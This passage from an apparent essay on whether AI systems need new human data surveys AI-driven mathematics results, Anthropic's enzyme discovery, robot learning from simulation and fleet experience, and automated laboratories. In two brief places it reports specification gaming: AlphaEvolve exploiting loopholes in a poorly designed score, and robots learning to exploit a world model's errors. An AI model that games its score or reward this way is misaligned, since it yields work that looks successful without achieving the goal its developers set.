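Shmuel Winograd's 1968 method already needed only 48 multiplications, but it assumes that $ab = ba$. That holds for numbers but not for matrix blocks, so the method can't be applied repeatedly in the same way. Whether AlphaEvolve's count was new therefore depends on how the problem is stated.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known answer in about three-quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) extended the work to 67 problems and warned that the system exploits loopholes in a badly designed score. So people's main contribution, apart from Gemini's training data, was to turn a mathematical question into a number that a program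 could safely maximise. This is easy for questions such as how many spheres fit around another sphere, and much harder for questions that need a general proof.

### Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, catalogues them on a website. When Epoch AI built a test from these problems, the site had 1,217 entries, 652 of them unsolved.

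The first big claim about AI and these problems was false. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding papers he had missed, but people had supplied all the mathematics.

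Seven months later OpenAI had a real result when one of its unreleased models disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says the disproof has already inspired further work. The disproof also shows how much a new proof can depend on earlier ones. The written proof is 18 pages long, but a later formal version has 1.2 million lines of Lean, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports. Most of those lines derive a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. The written proof could cite that theorem because people had already proved it.

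In August, OpenAI announced ten more results from a version of its model Astra, including solutions to several Erdős problems. Finding them would have cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, according to the announcement, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help. Software had checked the proofs, but SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that only a mathematician can confirm that a formal statement matches the original problem.

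Companies choose which successes to announce, so these results don't show how often a model succeeds. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test gives a better idea. Bloom picked 68 of the unsolved conjectures that seemed difficult and important. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

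Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, which brought the total to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Most of that was spent on failed attempts, since nobody could tell beforehand which problems Astra could solve. The low success rate may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it.

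It is unusually clear what the models had to work with. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), they had no internet access but could search 476,000 pure-mathematics papers dated up to 2022 and run computer algebra software. Nobody knew a solution to any of the 68 conjectures in August, so Astra can't have copied one from a known source. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, many through a single release from OpenAI.

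### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI's most famous claim concerns the equations for the motion of a fluid. Let $u$ be the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity (resistance to flow) and $f$ an outside force. For a fluid of constant density, in suitable units,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

One of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems is whether a fluid flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says it need not. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. Its speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite.

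People influenced the search before it started. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, which encouraged it to try its newest model on all the open ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity ($\nu=0$). They found that a fluid without viscosity can break down even without an outside force.

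OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. They told different groups to try different approaches and used the company's Codex software to pass the best ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

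Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had shown a related result, that the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. They alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports. OpenAI denies this and says that the proofs differ significantly. It says it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

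Outsiders cannot test that possibility. Even if no such data reached the model, the result came in a field where people were already making rapid progress. Martin Hairer of the Swiss university EPFL told NPR that everyone expected this prize problem to be the next one solved (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

Mathematicians who spoke to NPR in September believed the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, so there may be two different proofs. If so, Lean has verified only one of them, and people still have to check the written one.

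### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger release from the same model, of 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 it reported on, it claimed to have fully solved 63% and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases, and most of the rest were general proofs.

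The published families amount to about 9% of the problems posed. OpenAI left out results that it didn't consider significant enough, so the model may have solved more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to publish the failures too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A list of failures would help show which kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

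Most of these results took a much smaller search than Navier–Stokes did. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Sutherland says people should treat the single-agent claim as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. OpenAI released prompts for at most ten families, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance most of the other prompts contained.

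It is also unclear whether people or the model chose some of the problems. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed certain questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model has begun to do part of the work that, under the moderate version of the case for human data, only people do.

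#### What outsiders had checked by December

About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof, so people have to check the remaining 216 or so families by reading them. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a sign error, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Some reports said the company's mathematical advisory group had confirmed the results, but according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the group had not endorsed them. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable.

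Checking is slow partly because many of the papers are badly written. Information Age reports that one senior mathematician told a colleague he would have thrown one of them straight in the bin if he had received it as a journal editor.

OpenAI announced three further results on 26 October. One was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied, after checking that the Lean version addressed the right question. The committee doesn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not yet published. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* adds that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed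 in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable starting point for the other half of the problem, and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

On 4 December New Scientist reported that Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and others had found a solution to a harder problem, about the complexity of Boolean circuits, in one of OpenAI's published proofs. The model produced the mathematics, but people recognised this implication, which OpenAI may have missed. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which relays the story, says nobody had set the model the circuit problem as its main task.

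### Anthropic's enzyme system

A proof checker like Lean can't establish what an enzyme does. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. One agent noticed short repeated pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats were beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for an unknown protein. This arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

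Anthropic's scientists gave the initial instructions and did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments suggest that the system, called ART, might be programmable like CRISPR, but its function is still unknown. Anthropic published the work as a preprint, before other scientists had reviewed it. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released.

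A biologist in Copenhagen soon challenged the claim that Claude had found something unknown. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his statement that the find matched work he and his colleagues had already shared with Claude. The biologist, Mestre, said his team had studied the system for four years without publishing its findings, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. He questioned whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had drawn partly on his team's.

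Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not trained on users' input, and that its molecular biologists had no access to records of that input. If that is accurate, Claude found the system independently, though after Mestre's group. A team at Stanford has also described a comparable but distinct system. Several groups often make similar finds when everyone can search the same databases, so the overlap alone is weak evidence of copying.

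The agents' logs could provide better evidence. If they show step by step how the search narrowed from 200,000 genes to these repeats, they would support Anthropic's account, although a model could also be more likely to detect a pattern that was already in its training data.

Either way, the discovery required more than computation. The repeats exist because of how certain viruses happened to evolve, and the agents could find them only because someone had collected and sequenced the DNA. Claude's contribution was to notice a pattern in existing data that scientists could have missed for years.

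### Research ideas before and after testing

Two experiments on research proposals illustrate how a promising idea can fail as soon as someone tries it. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 researchers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics in language processing. They put all the proposals into a similar style so that reviewers couldn't easily tell the two groups apart. On a ten-point scale for novelty, 79 expert reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 and the researchers' ideas 4.84.

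Producing more ideas soon yielded mostly duplicates. The model wrote 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. The work on the "artificial hivemind" found similar repetition in metaphors, many of which were nearly identical.

A year later, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same three researchers had 43 experts carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each expert spent over 100 hours and wrote a short paper. Reviewers' scores then fell much more for the model's ideas than for the human ones, including on novelty, which closed the earlier gap. The human ideas scored slightly higher on several measures. The model's proposals had apparently seemed better than they were, so a novelty score given before an idea is carried out is poor evidence that a system has found something useful.

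Some AI-generated research that seems novel reuses existing work. In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 model-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased existing work or borrowed significantly from it.

All three studies used models from 2024 or early 2025, which are now several generations old, so their scores are best treated as a record of what older models could do. More recently, Meta said that its Muse Spark model, used through the ordinary chat window, helped mathematicians write six papers solving five open problems, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). That work was a collaboration with no comparison group of people working without the model, so it doesn't replicate the earlier experiments.

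### The cases side by side

All the systems in the table below also learned from large amounts of human text, except where the second column gives more detail.

| Case | Other human material | Who chose the problem | What the machine added | Who or what checked it | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad | A million problems and 300,000 proof steps | The contest's organisers | Proof search, and training on its own proofs | Lean | The organisers had solutions |
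| AlphaEvolve on 4×4 matrices | A starting program and a scoring function | DeepMind | Many rounds of program changes | An automatic score | Winograd's 1968 method, under a stronger assumption |
| GPT-5 on ten Erdős problems, 2025 | Published papers | Erdős | A literature search | Bloom | Existing papers had the solutions |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 476,000 papers | Erdős; Bloom made the selection | Proofs and counterexamples | Lean | None known in August 2026 |
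| Navier–Stokes | A stored copy of the internet | OpenAI, after a rumour about human results | A search by about 10,000 agents | Lean for one version; mathematicians are studying the written one | A related human result on the Euler equations |
| The 722 manuscripts | Earlier mathematics that the proofs cite | OpenAI, and possibly the model | About three hours of computing per result | Lean for 42%; people for the rest | No reliable overall count |
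| The ART enzyme system | A database of DNA sequences | Anthropic | A search through 200,000 genes | Anthropic's laboratory, before peer review | Unpublished work in Copenhagen |

### New results from human foundations

The mathematical results are strong evidence against the claim that models can only recombine what people have put into them. If a proof of an open problem counts as recombination because it uses known methods, then so do most human proofs. In Boden's terms, the proofs whose origins are known look more like exploration than transformation. For example, the Yang–Mills proof carried out a programme that a person had begun 40 years earlier.

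These systems also depend on people, but as with "zero data" training, much of what they depend on is past work. Astra solved its Erdős problems with a library that contained nothing later than 2022, and mathematicians have already posed thousands of questions that are still open. So by the standard of marginal value, these cases give little support to the idea that AI needs a large supply of new human mathematics, at least for the next few years.

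Good questions might run out before methods do. People and AI systems solved a quarter of Bloom's 68 conjectures within about two months. The rest are presumably harder, so the pace may not last, but worthwhile problems could still become scarce within a decade. Whether people or models wrote the next set would then matter a great deal. Models can already generate any number of unproved statements, but Bailey and colleagues found that the hard part is avoiding useless ones.

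Human attention is already scarce. OpenAI's model produced papers much faster than mathematicians can read them, and formal proof reduces only part of the work of reviewing them. In biology, even basic checks are slow, because Anthropic could not have learned what its enzyme system does in a living cell by doing more computing.

### Whether the results train later systems

A discovery becomes a source of novelty for AI systems only if some system learns from it. AlphaProof was trained on its own proofs, so most of its practice data was machine-made. AlphaEvolve puts its best programs into later prompts, but the underlying model doesn't learn from them unless developers train it on them, which Novikov and colleagues suggest as a next step. AlphaEvolve also found faster code that cut Gemini's training time by about 1%, but this gave Gemini nothing new to learn.

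OpenAI's agents reused their Euler solution in a prompt, and the company used its 4,000 problems for an evaluation. Neither use changes a model's weights by itself. But the 722 manuscripts are now public under an open licence, and Epoch AI expects published solutions to end up in the training data of later models. When it runs its own test on a new model, Epoch AI plans to leave out any problem solved before that model's training data ends.

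The effect will be tiny by volume at first. The 722 manuscripts equal about 0.15% of the number of papers in Epoch AI's offline library, which covers only one subject. Their marginal value is harder to judge. A model gains little from a proof it can already find every time, as Astra could with problem 74. It can gain more from one it finds only occasionally, such as problem 548, and a weaker model might learn from either. Proofs that people find unreadable may still be good training data, especially in Lean, where a developer can be confident that each step is valid.

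The written papers are riskier as training data. OpenAI keeps earlier versions public when it corrects a paper, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so a developer who collects the whole repository without checking its history could train a model on the faulty proofs along with the sound ones.

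## Simulation, robots and automated laboratories

A search for proofs can run entirely inside a computer, but a person or machine has to observe how a particular shirt folds or how much protein a new mixture makes, because neither can be computed from existing text. Physics simulators, learned world models, robots and automated laboratories can all give AI systems physical experience, but they differ in how much of that experience comes from the world and how much from people.

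### Physics simulators

A physics simulator calculates how objects move, using equations that people wrote. Reinforcement learning is much faster in a simulator than in the real world, and a simulator can train thousands of copies of a robot's policy at once.

A policy that always practises under the same conditions tends to depend on them. If the simulated floor never changes, for example, the policy may learn a walk that slips on any other floor. Developers therefore vary the simulator's settings at random, which they call domain randomisation. Let $\xi$ stand for settings such as friction, weight, motor delay and camera position, and let $R(\tau)$ be the reward for one simulated attempt $\tau$. Training looks for the policy weights $\theta$ with the highest average reward across all the settings:

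$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim(\pi_\theta,\,\xi)}\big[R(\tau)\big].$$

A policy trained on a range of simulated floors has a good chance of coping with a real floor that falls within that range. This works well for walking, where most of the uncertainty is about a few numbers, such as weight and friction. It doesn't help with effects that the simulator's equations leave out. If simulated cloth never clings to itself, whatever the settings, the robot can't practise separating two layers.

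Small errors matter more in long tasks. Suppose the simulator's prediction of the next moment is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. Over $T$ steps, the real success rate can then differ from the simulated one by up to

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

A three-minute task at 30 steps a second has 5,400 steps, so even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 allows a gap of 42 percentage points. This is a worst case, since a robot with cameras can correct many small deviations.

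A simulator computes the consequences of physics that people have already measured, much as self-play computes the consequences of the rules of Go. This can produce useful skills that nobody demonstrated, but not new contingent information, which has to come from observing the world. Nvidia trains GR00T N1, its model for humanoid robots, on simulated data alongside human recordings. It describes the training data as a pyramid, with web data and human video at the base, simulated data in the middle and a smaller amount of real robot data at the top.

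### Learned world models

A world model learns the effects of actions from recordings instead of calculating them from equations that people wrote. Given the observations so far, $o_1,\dots,o_t$, and an action $a_t$, it estimates

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_1,\dots,o_t,a_t).$$

Repeating this prediction produces a kind of interactive video in which a policy can be trained. Well-known examples are Nvidia's Cosmos models and Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates scenes that a user can move through.

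World models learn mostly from video, and people film most of it. A video can contain facts that the person filming never noticed. For example, someone who films a child pouring milk also records how milk splashes. A world model can combine such clips into a scene that nobody filmed, but it has no information about a particular mug's loose handle until a camera records it.

The combinations are also unreliable. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews image and video models and finds that they often produce plausible pictures without reliably representing cause and effect. Their weaknesses include physical reasoning and keeping a scene consistent over a long sequence. Standard tests tend to miss these problems because they mostly measure picture quality. A robot that practises in such a model can learn to exploit its mistakes. For example, if a simulated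 cup sometimes stays in the air when the gripper opens, the robot may be rewarded for letting go early and then break a real cup by doing the same.

Developers can use a world model more cautiously, to score a robot's actions rather than replace real practice. *NORA-1.5* (2025) trains a robot policy with rewards that come partly from a world model. *PhysBrain* (2025) cites several other projects that use video generation or world models to help a robot choose its actions. Such methods could reduce how much real practice a robot needs, but the world model would still need new recordings to correct its mistakes and keep up with changes in the world.

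### What people record for robots

The web holds a huge amount of text but very few records of the movements a robot should make, so developers have to create them. Teleoperation is the most direct way, because it records the exact commands the robot followed. It is also expensive, since every hour of data takes an hour of both an operator's and a robot's time. *GEN-1*, published by the robotics company Generalist in April 2026, adds that teleoperated movements are slow and less fluid, because operators can't feel what the robot touches, can't always see well and have to cope with delays.

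A person can instead do the work by hand, without a robot, while wearing sensors or holding a gripper with a camera attached. Generalist trained the base model of GEN-1 on more than 500,000 hours of data from cheap wearable devices and no robot data. Five months earlier, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* had reported 270,000 hours from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. If both figures count the same kind of recording, the company was adding about 550,000 hours a year.

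Ordinary first-person video is even easier to collect, but it shows what hands do without recording the forces involved or the commands a robot would need. Larger models may be better at learning from video despite this missing information. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, published work on how models, as they scale up, become able to transfer skills from human video to robots.

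Generalist's tests suggest that human recordings are very valuable. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones), GEN-0 succeeded 64% of the time on average, compared with 19% for a version without pre-training. GEN-1 reached 99%, with about an hour of robot data per task. The rise from 19% to 64% measures fairly directly what the human recordings added, but the rise to 99% is harder to interpret because GEN-1 also had more computing power, reinforcement learning and other improvements. Generalist chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and it acknowledges that some other tasks did not reach 99%.

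Robots may also need less new human data for each task than they used to. According to Humanoid Guide's *GEN-1.5*, an entry in a product catalogue, Generalist's next model learns new tasks from demonstrations lasting 3 to 12 seconds. That is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern that training on a large human dataset helps a model learn more from each later example.

### Robots that learn from their own attempts

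A robot that only imitates people tends to succeed only some of the time. Physical Intelligence's announcement of $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ (2025), its model that learns from experience, explains why. A small mistake, such as gripping a cup slightly too low, puts the robot in a situation that the demonstrations didn't cover. This makes another mistake more likely, and the errors build up. Additional flawless demonstrations don't solve this, because people rarely get into the situations that the robot's mistakes create.

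The company's method, described in the technical paper $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ (2025), has four steps:

1. It pre-trains a policy on demonstrations of many tasks, along with a second model that estimates how many steps remain until the task is complete.
2. It fine-tunes the policy on demonstrations of one task.
3. The robot attempts the task, and a person labels each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
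4. Software labels the robot's actions as good or bad according to how they changed the estimate. The policy trains on all of them with these labels, and then gets an instruction to produce only good ones.

If $V$ is minus the estimated number of remaining steps, the advantage of the actions between time $t$ and time $t+n$ is

$$A = -n + V_{t+n} - V_t.$$

Suppose the estimate falls from 100 remaining steps to 80 after the robot has taken 10. The advantage is $-10-80+100=10$, so these actions saved about 10 steps. The same calculation can also identify mistakes whose effects appear later. If a robot picks up part of a coffee machine at a bad angle, the estimated number of remaining steps can rise at that moment, well before the robot fails to insert the part.

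Practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the version that had learned from demonstrations of those tasks. People had corrected some of the attempts, so these results don't isolate the value of the robot's own experience. Tests on folding T-shirts and shorts isolate it better because they involved no corrections. After two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, the number of items folded per hour rose by about 50%. In another test, practice without corrections or new demonstrations taught a robot to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, which it did in 97% of attempts after two rounds of 600.

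#### Larger fleets

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) did this on a much larger scale, using up to 96 robots from the Chinese company AgiBot. The robots practised tasks such as folding clothes, plugging in a charger and packing a phone with its accessories. They learned first from human demonstrations and then from operators' corrections. In the last stage, they learned only from their own actions, though people labelled the outcomes and reset the scene after each attempt.

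In this last stage, the robots imitated their own successes and used their failures to choose which successes to study. Software took about three seconds of camera images and joint positions from shortly before each failure and converted each frame into a list of numbers, $z^{\text{fail}}_i$. It then searched each successful attempt for the most similar stretch by minimising

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left\lVert z^{\text{fail}}_i - z^{\text{success}}_{p_i}\right\rVert,$$

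where $M$ is the number of frames and $p_i$ is the successful frame matched to failed frame $i$. The policy then trained more often on the closest matches, which showed how other attempts had got past the same difficulty.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one policy on 16 AgiBot robots for eight tasks, ranging from restocking shelves to making tea. Their method also learns directly from failed attempts, by estimating how much reward each action is likely to lead to. The table gives average scores out of 100 for both projects.

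| Experiment | Human demonstrations | With human corrections | With robots' own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, five tasks | 36.3 | 81.0 | 97.3 |
| Wang and colleagues, eight tasks | 76 | 85 | 95 |

The rows aren't comparable because Wang and colleagues gave partial credit on their longer tasks. Their best result also used some human corrections during practice. Each stage in the fleet experiment added training as well as a new kind of data, so the last rise might partly reflect the extra training rather than the new data.

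But more human corrections alone would probably not have closed the gap. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, collecting corrections from more robots eventually stopped helping on two tasks and made a third worse. Policies that learned from the robots' own actions generally kept improving as the fleet grew. The final policies also beat six people who did the same tasks by remote control, by an average of 17 points. This shows that the robots had surpassed this kind of human demonstration, though not that they were better than people working with their own hands.

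Experience can also make a robot worse. In a test with 16 robots packing phones, the policy succeeded in 79.2% of trials before this last stage and 86.7% after it. Without matching failures to successes, the success rate fell to 64.2%, even though the policy was still imitating only successful attempts. With eight robots, the full method also lowered performance on two tasks, possibly because there were too few successes to cover the different ways of failing.

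These experiments mostly made robots more reliable at tasks that people had already taught them. The $\pi^{\ast}_{0.6}$ team says that its robots explore new solutions mainly through random variation and human corrections. Physical Intelligence expects demonstrations to define new behaviours and autonomous experience to perfect them, even if that experience becomes the largest source of data. Similarly, reinforcement learning clearly makes language models more reliable, but researchers disagree about whether it gives them new abilities.

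Generalist says GEN-1 can improvise. When something knocks a small metal washer out of position, the robot may put the washer down and pick it up again, or use its other hand. The company says such behaviour is well outside GEN-1's training data. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because that data includes half a million hours of people handling objects.

### How much data a fleet could collect

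Robots could soon match people on hours of data. A fleet of $N$ robots that works $h$ hours a day for $d$ days a year, and records for a share $u$ of that time, collects

$$H = N\,h\,d\,u$$

hours a year. Wang and colleagues got about 60 hours of data from 16 robots in four hours, so $u$ was about 0.94. At that rate, a robot that works eight hours a day, 250 days a year, records 1,875 hours. A fleet of 96 robots would record 180,000 hours a year and need almost three years to match GEN-1's 500,000 hours. About 270 robots could do it in one year, as could about 60 robots working around the clock. Keeping up with Generalist's estimated growth of 550,000 hours a year would take about 290 robots on the eight-hour schedule.

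These are small numbers for a manufacturer, so people are unlikely to stay ahead on volume of data for long. Variety is much harder to match. Generalist's recordings come from people doing many different things in thousands of places, whereas a fleet of robots that packs the same phone 100,000 times learns mostly about that one task. To collect equally varied data, robots would need to work in ordinary homes and businesses, and they would have to be useful before they could do that. Human recordings can help them reach that point, after which the robots' own experience could become the main source of data.

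Each hour of data also requires less human work. A teleoperator has to work for the whole hour. A robot takes two or three minutes to pack a phone, so an hour of recordings contains about 24 attempts. If a person needs 30 seconds after each attempt to record the outcome and put everything back, that is 12 minutes of work. The person also supplies much less information, a single yes or no for several thousand frames of robot movement. Each additional label is still very valuable, because the robots need labels to distinguish successes from failures.

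### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory can produce new observations, such as what happens in a mixture that no one has tried. Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences are among the start-ups building such laboratories. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes in detail an automated laboratory project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

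Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins using lysate, the contents of broken-up bacteria, instead of living cells. The team wanted to make a standard fluorescent protein more cheaply. In each round, GPT-5 chose sets of ingredients, and software checked that the laboratory could mix them. Robots then put the mixtures into plastic plates with hundreds of tiny wells, left the mixtures to react, usually for 20 hours, and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 received the results, wrote notes on what might explain them and designed the next round.

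The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published method, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. The team confirmed the result in larger tubes, with four repeats of each mixture. However, it compared its measurements with published figures for the earlier method instead of running both side by side.

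#### How much the model contributed

Before GPT-5 had access to the paper on the earlier method, it suggested several ingredients that had been important to that method's success, including ribose and potassium phosphate. It had presumably learned about them from human writing on biochemistry, but the data on how they performed in thousands of new combinations came from the laboratory.

People contributed much more than the word "autonomous" suggests. They chose the goal, wrote the robots' instructions, bought the ingredients that GPT-5 requested and diluted some of them so that the machines could measure them accurately. After the third round, they improved the lysate and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper on the earlier method. Costs then fell and yields rose sharply, but the cause is unclear because so many things had changed at once.

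The cost figures also raise doubts about the 40%. They imply that a litre of the best mixture cost about $1,280, against $1,676 for the earlier method. About five-sixths of that saving came from using less lysate and DNA, which the standard procedure added in the same amounts to every reaction. GPT-5 therefore probably wasn't responsible for that part of the saving, although its choice of other ingredients may have helped maintain the yield with less of both.

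The result was also fairly specific to the original protein. When Smith and colleagues used one of their best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared clearly in a standard test. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the project's limitations significant.

Testing was still essential. In some rounds, another language model acted as a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs before they were tested. Some of the best mixtures came from designs with high scores, and others from designs with low scores. This fits what Si and colleagues found earlier, that research ideas can seem better before they are tried than after.

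The measurements are experience data, since an AI system chose the mixtures and machines recorded the results. GPT-5 used the measurements in its prompts and files, but its weights didn't change. Smith and colleagues say the laboratory produced enough data to support reinforcement learning, which would let later models learn from it.

### What limits growth

Software faults are manageable. In a fleet of 96 robots, a fault occurred about every 22 minutes, or once every 35 hours per robot. The system restarted the affected robot's software while the others continued, and faults took up only 1.3% of robot time. People still had to repair broken hardware, so a larger fleet would need more technicians.

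Robots also learn less from each hour of practice as they improve, because they have fewer of the failures that show what needs improving. A robot that packs phones with a 98.3% success rate fails about once in 60 attempts, or once every two and a half hours. A fleet of 96 would still have a failure every minute or two, but a company with only a few robots would wait much longer for each one.

Safety limits what robots can try. A robot that experiments freely with boiling water can hurt someone, whereas a chess program can lose a million games harmlessly. Generalist says its model's unexpected actions are sometimes a strength and sometimes a liability. Developers may therefore keep relying on human demonstrations for dangerous tasks, even where trial and error would eventually work better.

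Laboratories can run more experiments in parallel if they can pay for the materials. OpenAI says reagents, the chemicals used in the reactions, become the limiting cost when a laboratory runs thousands of reactions in the time a human team would need for dozens. It is harder to speed up rounds of experiments that must run one after another. A 20-hour reaction would allow nearly one round a day, but the project completed only six rounds in six months. Even at the faster pace of the last three rounds, which took two months, a laboratory would complete about 180 in a decade. Automating more of the preparation could raise that number considerably, but each round would still take at least 20 hours.

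Resetting the task between attempts may be the easiest human job to remove from robot training. A robot that can pack a phone can probably learn to unpack it, and a camera could check whether the box is closed. But some tasks use up supplies. A robot that practises making coffee needs fresh beans and clean cups, which a person has to provide until other machines can.

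## Tests and indicators that could decide the question

Researchers can train a model only on old text and see whether it makes discoveries that people made later, or withhold one source of data from a modern model and measure how much worse it does. Both experiments would bear on the question more directly than results from one game, laboratory or fleet of robots, which can't settle a forecast about AI systems in general.

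### Models trained only on old text

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of this kind in February 2026. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would consider a system that passed to be artificial general intelligence (AGI).

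A pass would be strong evidence against the view that models only recombine what people have written. A failure would be harder to interpret, because Silver and Sutton also doubt that imitation leads to such discoveries. To separate the two positions, researchers could train one copy of the model further by trial and error, asking it to explain measurements from before 1911 and checking its predictions automatically. If experience matters as much as Silver and Sutton think, this copy should do far better than one trained only on the text.

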